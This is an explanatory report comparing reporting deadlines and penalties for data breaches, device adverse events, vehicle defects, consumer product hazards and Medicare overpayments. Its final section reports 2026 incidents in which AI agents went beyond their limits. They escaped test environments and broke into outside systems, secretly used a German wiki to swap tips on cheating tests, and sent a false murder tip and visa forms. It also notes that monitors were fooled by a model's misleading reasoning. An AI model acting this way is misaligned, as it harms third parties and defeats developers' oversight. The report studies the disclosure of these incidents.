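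HHS counts its 60-day notification deadline from the discovery of a breach. Crowell & Moring's *Delayed Notification of Cyberattacks May Trigger HIPAA Breach Notification Rule* (2026), a law firm's alert, explains that HHS presumes ransomware to be a breach of health data. According to the full alert, reprinted by Mondaq, a hospital can overcome this presumption only with a documented risk assessment showing a low probability that anyone compromised the data. Because the presumption holds until then, a hospital that can't finish the assessment within 60 days should notify on the basis of what it knows and send more information later.

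The clock starts before the investigation ends so that a hospital cannot extend its deadline by investigating slowly. Otherwise, the patients most in need of a warning would wait longest, even though thieves can use stolen insurance and bank details within days. A police request can justify a delay only if the request is specific and documented.

The rule is harder to defend for letters to patients than for reports to HHS. A regulator can read an uncertain first notice and wait for the supplement, but a patient who receives a letter about a theft that never happened may cancel bank cards for nothing, and the hospital can't take the letter back. Services Australia similarly told its auditors that it had to extract data to send each notice to the right person and consider the risks to vulnerable customers. HIPAA sets the same 60-day deadline for both notices. GDPR deals with the problem by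 setting different rules for each. Organizations must notify the regulator within 72 hours, but they must notify the people affected only if the risk to them is high, and then without undue delay.

#### The price of waiting

OSF paid $552,250 without admitting liability, and HHS will monitor its security improvements for two years. Two of the four findings covered by the payment concerned late notices, one to patients and one to HHS. The other two concerned the theft itself and OSF's failure to analyse its security risks properly. Notifying both on time would have avoided only the first two findings, so an unknown part of the payment was for lateness.

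Waiting may also have saved money. Suppose a hospital knows in June that thieves copied some records but can't tell which of its 500,000 patients they belong to. At $2 a letter, writing to everyone would cost $1 million. Waiting until October and writing only to the 53,907 affected patients would cost about $108,000. In this invented case, the hospital saves almost $900,000 by waiting, so it comes out ahead even if it expects to pay the whole $552,250. The real saving could be much smaller, because HIPAA requires letters only to people whose data the hospital reasonably believes someone accessed. A careful hospital would also count the cost of the two years of monitoring and any lawsuits over the delay.

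HHS opened its investigation in response to OSF's report, which contained the dates that proved the report was late. Like a late charge that falls only on firms that come forward, this can give a hospital that has already missed the deadline a reason to stay silent. Staying silent is riskier after a ransomware attack than after most failures, because the thieves may publish the data.

Other HHS settlements that involved a late or missing notice vary enormously. The amounts come from the alert on Mondaq.

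| Organisation | Year of settlement | People affected | Payment | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence Health | 2017 | 836 | $475,000 | $568 |
| Vision Upright MRI | 2025 | 21,778 | $5,000 | $0.23 |
| MMG Fusion | 2026 | About 15 million | $10,000 | Less than $0.001 |
| OSF Healthcare | 2026 | 53,907 | $552,250 | $10 |

The cases involved different violations, and HHS can take an organisation's finances into account, which may explain the smallest payments. The Presence Health settlement comes closest to showing the penalty for lateness alone, because HHS described it as its first enforcement action focused on the timing of a notice. The company reported the loss of paper records 101 days after discovering it, which was 41 days late, and paid about $11,600 per late day. OSF paid at most about $5,500 per late day, assuming its whole settlement was for lateness.

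Under HIPAA's rules, each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation, so the penalty rises with time, up to an annual cap. In these settlements, the amounts did not rise with the length of the delay. A hospital's lawyer would learn from them that reporting late can be expensive, but not that reporting on day 90 is much cheaper than reporting on day 160.

### Whether notification laws reduce harm

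American states adopted breach-notification laws in different years, so economists could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used consumers' reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

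The laws could work in two ways. People who receive a notice can close accounts or watch for fraud, and companies that fear having to send one can improve their security. The estimate does not separate these effects. It also relies on consumers' complaints, and people who learn of a breach from a letter may be more likely to complain about fraud, which would hide part of the benefit. Kesari found that complaints fell where firms also had to notify the state's attorney general, which suggests that notifying an authority has a benefit beyond that of notifying consumers.

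Many of the early laws did not set a deadline in days. California's, the first, required notice "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay." The 6.1% figure is therefore mainly evidence for a duty to notify, not for a fixed deadline.

#### What companies keep quiet

Companies can also make a notification law less effective at reducing harm by hiding breaches. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that listed companies disclosed with attacks they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month when a company disclosed an attack and by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders discovered a withheld one. The study estimated that managers disclosed an attack when investors already put the chance that one had occurred at 40%.

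For a company worth $1 billion, these falls amount to $7 million for a disclosed attack and $36 million for one that is withheld and later discovered. If the same attack could cause either loss, disclosing it is cheaper on average when the chance of discovery is above 19%. But managers appear to withhold the more severe attacks, so much of the difference may reflect the greater damage from those attacks rather than the failure to disclose them. If a severe attack costs $36 million either way, disclosing it does not reduce the loss. A breach register may then resemble EPA's audit disclosures, with many minor cases and few of the most severe.

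#### Security spending

Researchers can rarely see what a company spends on security. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, Murciano-Goroff (2019) instead checked how up to date organisations' web server software was. Newer versions fix known flaws, and outsiders can see which version a server runs. Disclosure laws appeared to have a modest effect on how up to date firms kept their software.

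Server software is only a small part of security. A company that responded by encrypting its customer records or training its staff would show no improvement on this measure. Companies had an extra reason to encrypt where the law exempted encrypted data from notification. The result is still a reason to doubt that the fall in identity theft came mainly from better security, since warnings to consumers alone could have caused it.

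### Early and vague filings under the US securities rule

Short deadlines can lead companies to report incidents before anyone knows how serious they are. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) introduced its four-day rule in December 2023, and companies report under it in a section of the form reserved for material incidents. In January 2024, Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise both used that section to report that attackers had read some employees' emails. Both said the incident had not materially affected their operations, and neither had determined that it was likely to affect their finances.

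The deadline may not have started to run for either company, because neither had determined that its incident was material. They may have filed early for fear that the SEC would later judge them too slow, or to be open with customers. A cautious lawyer would rather risk confusing investors by reporting in the wrong section than risk an investigation by reporting too late. This is a mild form of the over-reporting that Takáts modelled in banks.

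In May 2024, Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC's corporate finance division, asked companies to use a different section for immaterial incidents and those they had not yet assessed. He wanted companies to keep making voluntary disclosures without making it harder for investors to tell which incidents mattered. This works only if companies label their incidents honestly, and asking banks to state how suspicious they are has the same limitation.

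A company that has four days to report an attack may know only that someone entered its network, so investors may get a vague filing. The SEC's rule lets the company state what it hasn't yet determined and amend the filing later, but a company could use uncertainty as an excuse after it has learned more. In October 2024, the SEC fined four technology companies for misleading statements about earlier intrusions. Unisys paid the most, $4 million, after describing cyber risks as hypothetical although it knew that attackers had taken data from its network. These statements came before the four-day rule, so a short deadline didn't cause them, but they show why a regulator can't assume that every vague report is the best a company could do.

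Short deadlines also give attackers another way to pressure a victim. In November 2023, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, a software company it claimed to have hacked, had not reported the attack within four days. The complaint had no legal force because the rule had not yet taken effect. Still, attackers can make a company that hides a breach more likely to be caught, so a company that doubts they will stay quiet after being paid has more reason to report.

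How much harm an early filing can do depends heavily on who reads it. CISA can use a rough notice to warn other companies about an ongoing attack, even if some details turn out to be wrong. Investors may sell shares in response to the same notice, and a correction a month later does not recover their losses. A 24-hour deadline is therefore easier to justify for a confidential report to a security agency than for a public statement to the stock market.

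### Separating the deadline from the penalty

None of these studies separates the effect of an escalating penalty from that of a deadline. Romanosky and colleagues compared states with and without a notification law, and Amir and colleagues compared disclosed and withheld attacks. Neither comparison varies only the fine for each day of delay.

Such a study could start with Florida's law. A company that misses the deadline can owe $1,000 a day for the first 30 days, then $50,000 for each further period of up to 30 days. After 180 days, the fine can reach its maximum of $500,000. A notice 101 days late, as OSF's was, could cost $180,000.

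In 2014, Florida shortened its deadline from 45 days to 30 and kept the same scale of fines. Researchers could estimate the effect of the deadline alone by comparing how long companies took to give notice before and after the change. They would have to include only breaches covered by both versions of the law, because the new version also covered more kinds of data and required companies to notify the state of breaches affecting at least 500 people. To measure the effect of the escalating fine, they could compare Florida with Colorado, which also allows 30 days but has no similar daily scale. Both comparisons would need the date each company discovered its breach.

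## Defects found late or only partly understood: devices, vehicles, products and billing

US regulators of medical devices, vehicles, consumer products and Medicare billing have each had to decide how sure a firm must be that there is a problem before its reporting deadline starts to run. A hospital that finds a ransom note on its computers knows at once that something has happened, but the maker of an insulin pump may hear only that a patient died and may need months to learn whether the pump played any part.

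### Devices: reporting on suspicion

The federal rule in the eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* gives a device manufacturer 30 calendar days to report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) after receiving information that "reasonably suggests" its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. The information can come from any source, and the definitions in the eCFR's *21 CFR Part 803* treat the manufacturer as aware of an event as soon as any employee is. The deadline shortens to five working days when action is needed to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or when the FDA has asked for faster reports.

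A manufacturer's deadline for reporting to FDA can start before it knows why a device failed. In an example from FDA's *Summary of MDR Reporting Requirements*, a hospital tells a manufacturer that its device failed and a patient died. That message starts the 30-day reporting deadline. The manufacturer then investigates the cause, and if it finds that the device could not have contributed to the death, it documents why. If it learns information missing from the first report, it has 30 days to send a supplement.

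Manufacturers investigate many reported problems without examining the device. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*, a study of FDA's databases, found that the manufacturer had evaluated the device in only 37% of 5.1 million reported cases from 2015 to 2019. An implant may still be inside the patient, or a hospital may have thrown a pump away. If manufacturers had to report a problem only after confirming its cause, FDA might never learn of many of these cases.

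The American deadline is long by international standards. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, a comparison of five authorities, lists EU limits of two days for a serious public health threat, ten for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, and 15 for other serious incidents.

#### How many reports arrive late

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) compared the date each manufacturer said it had learned of an event with the date FDA received the report. The study covered 4,432,548 reports from 3,028 manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022.

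| Time from the manufacturer's notice to FDA's receipt | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| 31–180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid date | 685,094 | 15.5% |

*Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, from the journal's publisher, BMJ Group, puts the number of reports that missed the deadline at over 1.2 million, but that figure counts every report without a valid date as late. Among reports with valid dates, about 600,000 of 3.7 million (16%) were late, and 1,004 of the late reports concerned deaths. Two thirds of the late reports arrived more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event, so most missed the deadline by a wide margin.

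The true share of late reports could be higher. Manufacturers supplied the dates themselves, and MedTech Dive, a trade news site, notes that the FDA's database doesn't mark which reports were due within five working days. A report sent on day 20 about an urgent hazard therefore counted as on time.

Three manufacturers filed 54.8% of the late reports, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025). BD filed 25.2%, Medtronic 19.5% and Dentsply 10.1%. These are shares of all late reports, so a firm that sells millions of devices can rank high while filing most of its reports on time. The late share was 22.4% for high-risk devices and 6.9% for low-risk ones.

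BD told MedTech Dive that its late reports came from a review of 2 million service records dating from 2018, not from customer complaints. It carried out the review after an FDA inspection in March 2020 and found events that it should have reported. If this is right, employees had recorded the malfunctions at the time, but nobody had recognised them as reportable. BD filed the reports because of an inspection, two years after it had missed the deadline. A heavy fine for each late report would have punished it for searching thoroughly.

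Other late reports are harder to excuse. One glucose monitor accounted for 7% of all late reports, or about 42,000. Its manufacturer had steadily filed other reports on time, then sent all the late ones in the month it recalled the device. It may have withheld them until the recall, or the recall may have led it to review old complaints again. Journalists found that Philips had accumulated thousands of reports before it notified FDA of a fault in its breathing machines. It recalled more than 15 million of the machines in 2021.

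Everhart and colleagues could not determine why manufacturers reported late or whether the delays harmed patients. They had no comparison group without a deadline, so they could measure compliance with the 30-day limit but not its effect. They recommend warning letters, follow-up enforcement and a public list of the firms with the most late reports. They also recommend that researchers search insurance claims and health records for device problems, which would work even if manufacturers did not report them.

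### Vehicles: reporting on determination

A carmaker has much less time to file, but the period starts later. According to the Department of Transportation, it must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five business days of determining that a safety-related defect exists. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* lets it first file only its name, the vehicles affected and a description of the defect, but it must send the rest later. Amendments that NHTSA made in 2013 also require updates within five working days.

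Manufacturers objected to the five-day deadline early on. The truck maker International Harvester asked NHTSA for 15 days instead (Carter, 1971, *FMVSR Interpretation*). But ten extra days matter little compared with the time a carmaker can take to determine that a defect exists, for which the rule sets no fixed limit.

Courts have partly closed this gap. In 1983 a federal court held that a carmaker's duty begins when it determines, or should have determined, that a safety defect exists. But to use that ruling, NHTSA has to work out years later what the engineers should have concluded, often after people have died.

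#### Early-warning data

Congress tried another remedy in 2000, when it passed the TREAD Act after a series of fatal tyre failures. NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002) put the act's early-warning provisions into effect. According to NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting Regulations*, carmakers must every month send the agency their letters to dealers and owners about defective equipment, and must report foreign safety recalls within five days of deciding on them. Every quarter, they send data such as counts of injury claims, complaints and warranty repairs.

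Carmakers report these quarterly figures without having to decide whether anything is defective. NHTSA can therefore notice a cluster of complaints before the manufacturer admits to a problem, as long as the data are in useful categories. In 2013 NHTSA made manufacturers of light vehicles split their brake figures into two groups, because a rise in one kind of brake fault can go unnoticed in a combined total.

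A carmaker that sends NHTSA a wrong or incomplete report can escape criminal liability by correcting it within 30 days of the report date (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). If it sent no report, it has 30 days from the due date to send one. These deadlines don't depend on when the carmaker discovers its mistake, so a carmaker that finds it on day 40 is too late.

#### General Motors' ignition switch

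General Motors (GM) fitted the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of the "run" position while someone was driving. The car then went into "accessory" mode, which made steering and braking harder and disabled the airbags, according to the ABA Journal's *GM to pay record $35M civil penalty for delayed action*. Gardner Business Media's *GM to Pay $900 Million to Settle Criminal Probe* dates GM's discovery of the defect to 2001, a year before the switch went into production.

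For years, GM's engineers treated the stalls as an inconvenience to customers, because a driver could still steer a stalled car to the side of the road. They did not connect the stalls with crashes where the airbags had not inflated. GM later commissioned an investigation by the lawyer Anton Valukas, which found that many of the engineers did not understand that the airbags didn't work when a car was in accessory mode. In 2006 GM approved a stiffer switch without changing its part number, so investigators who compared older and newer cars had no sign that the switches differed, and it took them longer to find the cause.

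Accidents linked to the switch had begun by 2005, and GM officials knew by the spring of 2012 that it had caused deaths, according to Courthouse News. GM's recall committee formally decided on a recall on 31 January 2014. GM notified NHTSA on 7 February, exactly five working days later, which was on time if counted from GM's own determination.

NHTSA didn't accept that date. Under the *General Motors Consent Order* (2014), GM agreed to pay $35 million, the legal maximum for a related series of violations, for missing the five-day limit. It also owed $7,000 for each day it was late answering NHTSA's questions about the recall. At that rate, a year's delay would cost about $2.6 million, which is a weak escalating penalty for a large carmaker. The Department of Transportation asked Congress to raise the $35 million maximum to $300 million, and in 2015 Congress raised it to $105 million.

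The criminal case cost GM far more. In September 2015, the company agreed to forfeit $900 million and accept an independent monitor. It admitted concealing the defect from NHTSA from the spring of 2012 to about February 2014, according to *General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture*. The settlement therefore penalized GM for the period when it understood the danger, not for the earlier decade when its staff had the evidence but had not put it together.

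Even the number of deaths depends on how certain the cause must be. The Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* gives 15, the number GM had acknowledged. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) gives 124, the number accepted by a compensation fund that GM had set up.

#### Why a firm may avoid a conclusion

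When the reporting deadline runs from the date a carmaker determines that a defect exists, the carmaker has a reason to delay or avoid that determination. This is a further problem beyond the incentive not to look for defects, because the carmaker may already have the crash reports and warranty claims on file. It can order another test, pass the question to another committee or describe the fault in milder words. A GM training presentation from 2008, which came to light during NHTSA's investigation, advised staff to write that a part "does not perform to design" instead of calling it a defect.

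Carmakers can also have an honest reason to wait before reporting a defect. A recall can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and recalling the wrong part leaves drivers in danger while they believe their cars are safe. Under US rules, a carmaker that reports a safety defect generally has to recall the vehicles as well, so it can't easily report a suspicion and keep investigating. A device manufacturer can do both, because an adverse-event report does not commit it to a recall.

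The early-warning data were meant to help during this period of doubt, but they didn't in GM's case. NHTSA staff considered complaints about the cars' airbags in 2007 and decided against a formal investigation. They, too, hadn't connected the airbag problems to the switch. One failure doesn't show that the data are useless, since early recalls prompted by the data attract less attention. No one seems to have compared delays before and after the TREAD Act.

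### Consumer products: a short time to investigate

Makers, importers and distributors of household goods must report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) "immediately" when they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect which could create a substantial hazard, or that it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. CPSC's regulations define "immediately" as within 24 hours. A firm that isn't sure whether its information meets this standard can investigate first, ordinarily for no more than ten working days.

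Suppose an importer of heaters receives a worrying complaint on Monday 1 June. It should finish its investigation by 15 June and, if the evidence supports a report, file one by 16 June. The investigation can take longer only if the importer can show that the extra time was reasonable. CPSC also assumes that a firm knows what a reasonable firm in its position would know, so the deadlines still apply if the importer leaves the complaint unread.

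Two cases show what late reporting has cost. One involved dehumidifiers made by the Chinese company Gree, and the other involved portable air conditioners from Royal Sovereign, a New Jersey importer.

| | Gree | Royal Sovereign |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold in the United States | More than 2 million | About 33,570 |
| Knew of the danger by | September 2012 | November 2010 |
| Reported the defects | About nine months late | August 2021 |
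| Fires linked to the products | More than 450 | At least 42 |
| Penalties on the companies | $91 million | $8 million criminal fine, plus a $16 million civil penalty of which $100,000 was payable |

The Department of Justice's *Gree Subsidiary Sentenced for Failure to Report Dangerous Dehumidifiers* reports that Gree's American subsidiary kept selling its dehumidifiers for at least six months after its executives learned that the machines were catching fire. The companies told CPSC about the fires about six months late and recalled the machines almost a year after learning of the defects. In June 2025, a judge sentenced two of the subsidiary's executives, the first individuals convicted of such a failure to report, to 38 and 40 months in prison. Both have appealed, according to Cooley's *First-Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025).

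The $91 million reflects more than the nine-month delay. Feldman (2023) says in *Statement of Commissioner Peter A Feldman on Guilty Verdicts Against Gree Executives* that the executives also sold the machines with false safety certification marks. Continuing to sell a product known to catch fire would also have made any court less lenient.

Royal Sovereign waited much longer and lied. In November 2010, CPSC wrote to the company about a fire in a patient's room at a medical facility. The company replied that it knew of two fires and no defect. According to the charge in the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Royal Sovereign International, Inc*, a manager had emailed the chief executive a list of about 16 such fires four months earlier. At least 12 more fires followed the false reply, including one in 2016 that killed a mother and injured her two children. The company took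 almost five more years to report.

In the civil case, Royal Sovereign agreed to the maximum penalty of $16.025 million. The government suspended all but $100,000 because the company could not pay, according to the Department of Justice's *New Jersey Company Pleads Guilty and Agrees to Restitution and Civil Penalty*. A related company had paid $20,000 in 2000 to settle allegations that it failed to report heaters that posed a fire risk. The chief executive signed that settlement himself, but it evidently did not deter him. CPSC knew about one fire and asked the right question in 2010, but it received a false answer. It needed a way to check the company's complaint records, because a shorter deadline would not have made the answer true.

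It is unknown whether these cases have made other firms report sooner. Morrison Foerster (2025) counts Royal Sovereign's as only the second criminal resolution with a company under the Act, so firms may still think prosecution is unlikely. Even a prompt report prevents harm only if owners respond to the recall. In 2023, a decade after Gree's first recall, CPSC was still warning people to stop using the dehumidifiers, which it thought might be connected to four deaths.

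### Billing: stopping the clock to investigate

In health-care billing, a late report costs public money but usually doesn't endanger anyone, and regulators have allowed more time. A clinic or hospital overpaid by Medicare, the US health programme mainly for older people, must report and return the excess within 60 days of identifying it. This duty applies to overpayments identified within six years of the payment. Under the False Claims Act, a provider that knowingly keeps the money can owe triple damages and a penalty for each claim.

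Until 2025, a Medicare provider counted as having identified an overpayment only once it had also calculated the amount, or should have done so through reasonable diligence. Baird Holm's *New CMS Regulations on Medicare Repayment Effective 2025* describes a general belief that the investigation had no set time limit as long as it moved at a reasonable speed. The deadline resembled the carmakers' because a provider could postpone it by not finishing its calculations. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which administers Medicare, had said that six months should normally be enough, but only in its commentary on the rule.

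The current rule, in the eCFR's *Requirements for reporting and returning of overpayments*, took effect on 1 January 2025. The 60 days now start when a provider knows of an overpayment, even if it doesn't know the amount. If the provider suspects that the same mistake affected other claims, a timely, good-faith investigation suspends the deadline. The suspension ends when the provider finishes investigating and calculates the total, or 180 days after it identified the first overpayment, whichever comes first. The provider then has the rest of the 60 days to report and return the money.

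Morgan Lewis's *Tick-Tock* (2024) reproduces CMS's example of a physician whose poor records led to one wrong claim and perhaps many others. The table extends this example.

| Investigation begins | Investigation ends | Days left of the 60 | Refund due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | – | Day 60 |
| Day 10 | Day 100 | 50 | Day 150 |
| Day 10 | Still running on day 180 | 50 | Day 230 |
| Day 50 | Still running on day 180 | 10 | Day 190 |

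A provider that begins investigating early therefore has more time left at the end. Goodwin's *An Overview of the 60-day Rule and Prior CMS Regulations* (2024) says that CMS wanted to avoid piecemeal refunds, but that the new rule arguably leaves providers worse off because the clock can now start before they know the exact amount. Ropes & Gray's *CMS Issues Final Rules for Medicare Parts A and B Overpayments* (2024) adds that 180 days may be too short for a large hospital group, and that the rule doesn't explain what to do if the investigation is unfinished by then. A provider can estimate the total from a statistical sample if it describes the method.

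CMS also made the rule more lenient in one respect, after a federal court struck down the "reasonable diligence" test in 2018 for imposing False Claims Act liability for mere negligence. The clock now starts only when a provider knows of the overpayment, deliberately ignores it or recklessly disregards it, so a billing clerk's careless oversight may no longer start it.

Because these changes have opposing effects on refunds, comparing refunds before and after 2025 would not isolate the effect of the suspension, and no such comparison seems to exist. The suspension also postpones the report along with the refund, so Medicare may receive no report for more than seven months. That delay matters little in billing, but it would matter for a fault that keeps injuring people. For such a fault, a regulator could suspend only the deadline for the full account and still require a first notice, as the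 staged cyber rules do.

### The four clocks compared

| | Devices | Vehicles | Consumer products | Medicare billing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Information that reasonably suggests the device may have contributed | Determination of a safety defect | Information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the product is dangerous | Knowing receipt or retention of an overpayment |
| Does "should have known" count? | Yes, if any employee has the information | Yes, under court rulings | Yes | Only deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard |
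| Time to investigate before reporting | Within the 30 days | No set limit before determination | Ordinarily ten working days | Up to day 180, then the rest of the 60 days |
| Duty to update | Supplement within 30 days | Within five working days | Full report after the first one | None comparable, since the provider normally reports the total once |

No study compares these triggers on similar failures. The device records show that when companies report on suspicion, officials have to search a large number of reports for the few that reveal a new danger. FDA received about 110,000 reports a month during the period that Everhart and colleagues studied, and 65% of them concerned malfunctions rather than deaths or injuries. The GM case shows the opposite problem, since NHTSA received no defect report for almost two years after GM knew that people had died.

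The choice of standard would change the deadline by months for the company with the faulty hospital letters. Under the device standard, what its engineer saw in May would probably count as the company's knowledge, so the report would be due in June, before anyone there understood the problem. Under the consumer-product standard, the report would be due by mid-July, or earlier if the regulator decided that the engineer should have recognised the danger. Under the overpayment standard, the company could wait until mid-February if it identified the failure on 2 July and began investigating ten days later. Under the vehicle standard, the five days would start only when its managers determined that the fault was a safety defect, unless a court later decided that they should have done so sooner.

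## How AI developers reported failures in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed a series of incidents in which their models interfered with other organisations' websites and computer systems during testing or training. The models were working as agents, carrying out tasks in many steps by operating software. Like the company with the faulty hospital letters, the developers often discovered an incident months after it happened. Anthropic also had to correct its first explanation of why its models behaved as they did.

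### Seven cases and their dates

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website as a message board* (Nolan, 2026) describes an earlier case in which OpenAI's agents spent about two months exchanging tips on cheating in tests on DseWiki, a largely dormant German website about programming. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that an OpenAI agent also breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June.

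Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. On 9 September, it disclosed that an earlier model had broken into another organisation's system in January, according to KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. In July, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Claude also sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, according to NDTV Profit.

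The Hugging Face dates in the table come from OpenAI's August technical report and press coverage of it. A dash means none of these sources gives a date.

| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to those affected | Notice to government | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face already knew | – | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
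| OpenAI: German website | Spring | – | – | To the EU, by 7 September | Early September, by Reuters |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | June | – | September | September | – |
| Anthropic: three breaches | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | – | 30 July |
| Anthropic: fourth breach | January | August | By 9 September | – | 9 September |
| Anthropic: false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | Police on 7 October, White House by 9 October | 9 October, by the police and then Anthropic |
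| Anthropic: visa forms | August 2025 or 2026 (19 forms), May 2026 (one form) | Late September | 8 October | State Department on 8 October, White House by 9 October | 9 October |

Press reports disagree about when Claude sent 19 of the visa forms. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a State Department official for the date of August 2025, while HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* gives August 2026. The earlier date looks more likely because PJ Media and 24h's *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn, gửi biểu mẫu lên*, a Vietnamese report based on the Washington Post, both mention the August forms before the one from May. HuffPost Greece relied on other press reports and may have assumed that both months fell in the same year. The State Department heard about the forms 13 or 14 months after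 Claude sent them if the date was August 2025, or five to ten weeks after if it was August 2026.

These are the gaps for the other cases with enough dates to calculate them. Where an account gives only a month, the gap is a range from the shortest possible to the longest.

| Case | Event to discovery | Discovery to notice | Event to notice | Discovery to developer's publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
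| Hugging Face | 7–9 days | None needed | – | 1 day |
| Medicare portal | – | – | 63–121 days | – |
| Three breaches, counted from the earliest | 85–114 days | 3 days | 88–117 days | 6 days |
| Fourth breach | 182–242 days | At most 39 days | 182–251 days | 9–39 days |
| False police tip | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days | 11 days |

In Anthropic's cases, most of the delay came before the company knew anything had happened. The police heard about the false tip after 81 days, and Anthropic didn't know about it for the first 72. A reporting deadline that started at discovery could have shortened that delay by nine days at most.

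Those nine days are still harder to explain than the three days in July. In July, Anthropic identified the three breaches on a Friday and began contacting the organisations on the Monday. In the later case, it took seven working days to tell the police about a single form on a public website. It contacted the police on 7 October, the State Department on 8 October and the White House's new AI unit on 9 October, the day it published its report. This timing suggests that Anthropic notified people when the report was ready rather than as it confirmed each case, although checking whether the tip had reached anyone may also have taken time.

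In another case, Anthropic was slow to detect a problem but quick to respond. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work, through access that stayed open for several weeks. An outsider tipped off the company in April, and it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning that one of its most capable models was exposed. The public learned of the incident only from a later risk report.

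Those affected rarely noticed the failures themselves. Hugging Face did, and DseWiki's moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June. But the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not detected the breaches. The Philadelphia police found the tip in their records only after Anthropic told them about it, because a filter had marked it as spam. If Anthropic had not disclosed these cases, the people affected might never have known about them.

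### How developers found old failures

Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. On 23 July, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It had a transcript of each run, which recorded what the model wrote and did. The next day, it identified the three breaches, which involved six runs.

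Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why the company hadn't found the breaches sooner. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six that led to a breach. A 10% sample would have had about a 47% chance, and a reviewer would still have had to recognise the problem.

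The July search also missed a case. To disclose quickly, Anthropic used an "agentic search", in which an AI agent looks for relevant records, but it missed a batch of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic found the batch in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was preparing to investigate the breaches. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, a scan of this batch revealed the January breach. The outside investigation therefore helped before it produced any findings, because Anthropic had to check what it was handing over.

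Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. An initial scan found signs of internet access in 9.2 million of them, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four breaches again and no others as severe.

Automated review can miss incidents when a model's written reasoning is misleading. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read this reasoning, on its three main incidents. The monitors would have missed the most worrying one, because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors treated this as true. The wider search did catch that incident, but it could have missed others with equally misleading reasoning.

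The October cases came from a further search for milder behaviour. PJ Media quotes Anthropic as explaining that it looked first for serious incidents and then for cases in which a model used real websites in ways the company hadn't intended. This order helps explain why it found the false tip on 28 September, more than two months after the review began. The tip was also easy to overlook because sending it broke no explicit instruction, so a search limited to disobedience could have missed it. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or make purchases, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms.

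Anthropic's review is some evidence against the prediction that a firm will avoid looking for its own failures. Anthropic searched far more widely than it had before and published much of what it found. But it started only after OpenAI's disclosure, which had followed an announcement by the victim. By 23 July, customers and journalists were likely to ask every large developer whether its tests had the same problem, so not looking had become riskier. The episode doesn't show that a developer would search as thoroughly without such pressure.

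All four breaches happened in tests built by the same contractor, Irregular. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026) reports that Irregular was testing models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and that some of its simulated networks were connected to the real internet. A contractor that discovers such a fault could warn all its customers at once, whereas each developer can search only its own transcripts. 24h reports that Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents similar to Anthropic's, but it gives no dates, so its report can't be used to compare their delays with those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

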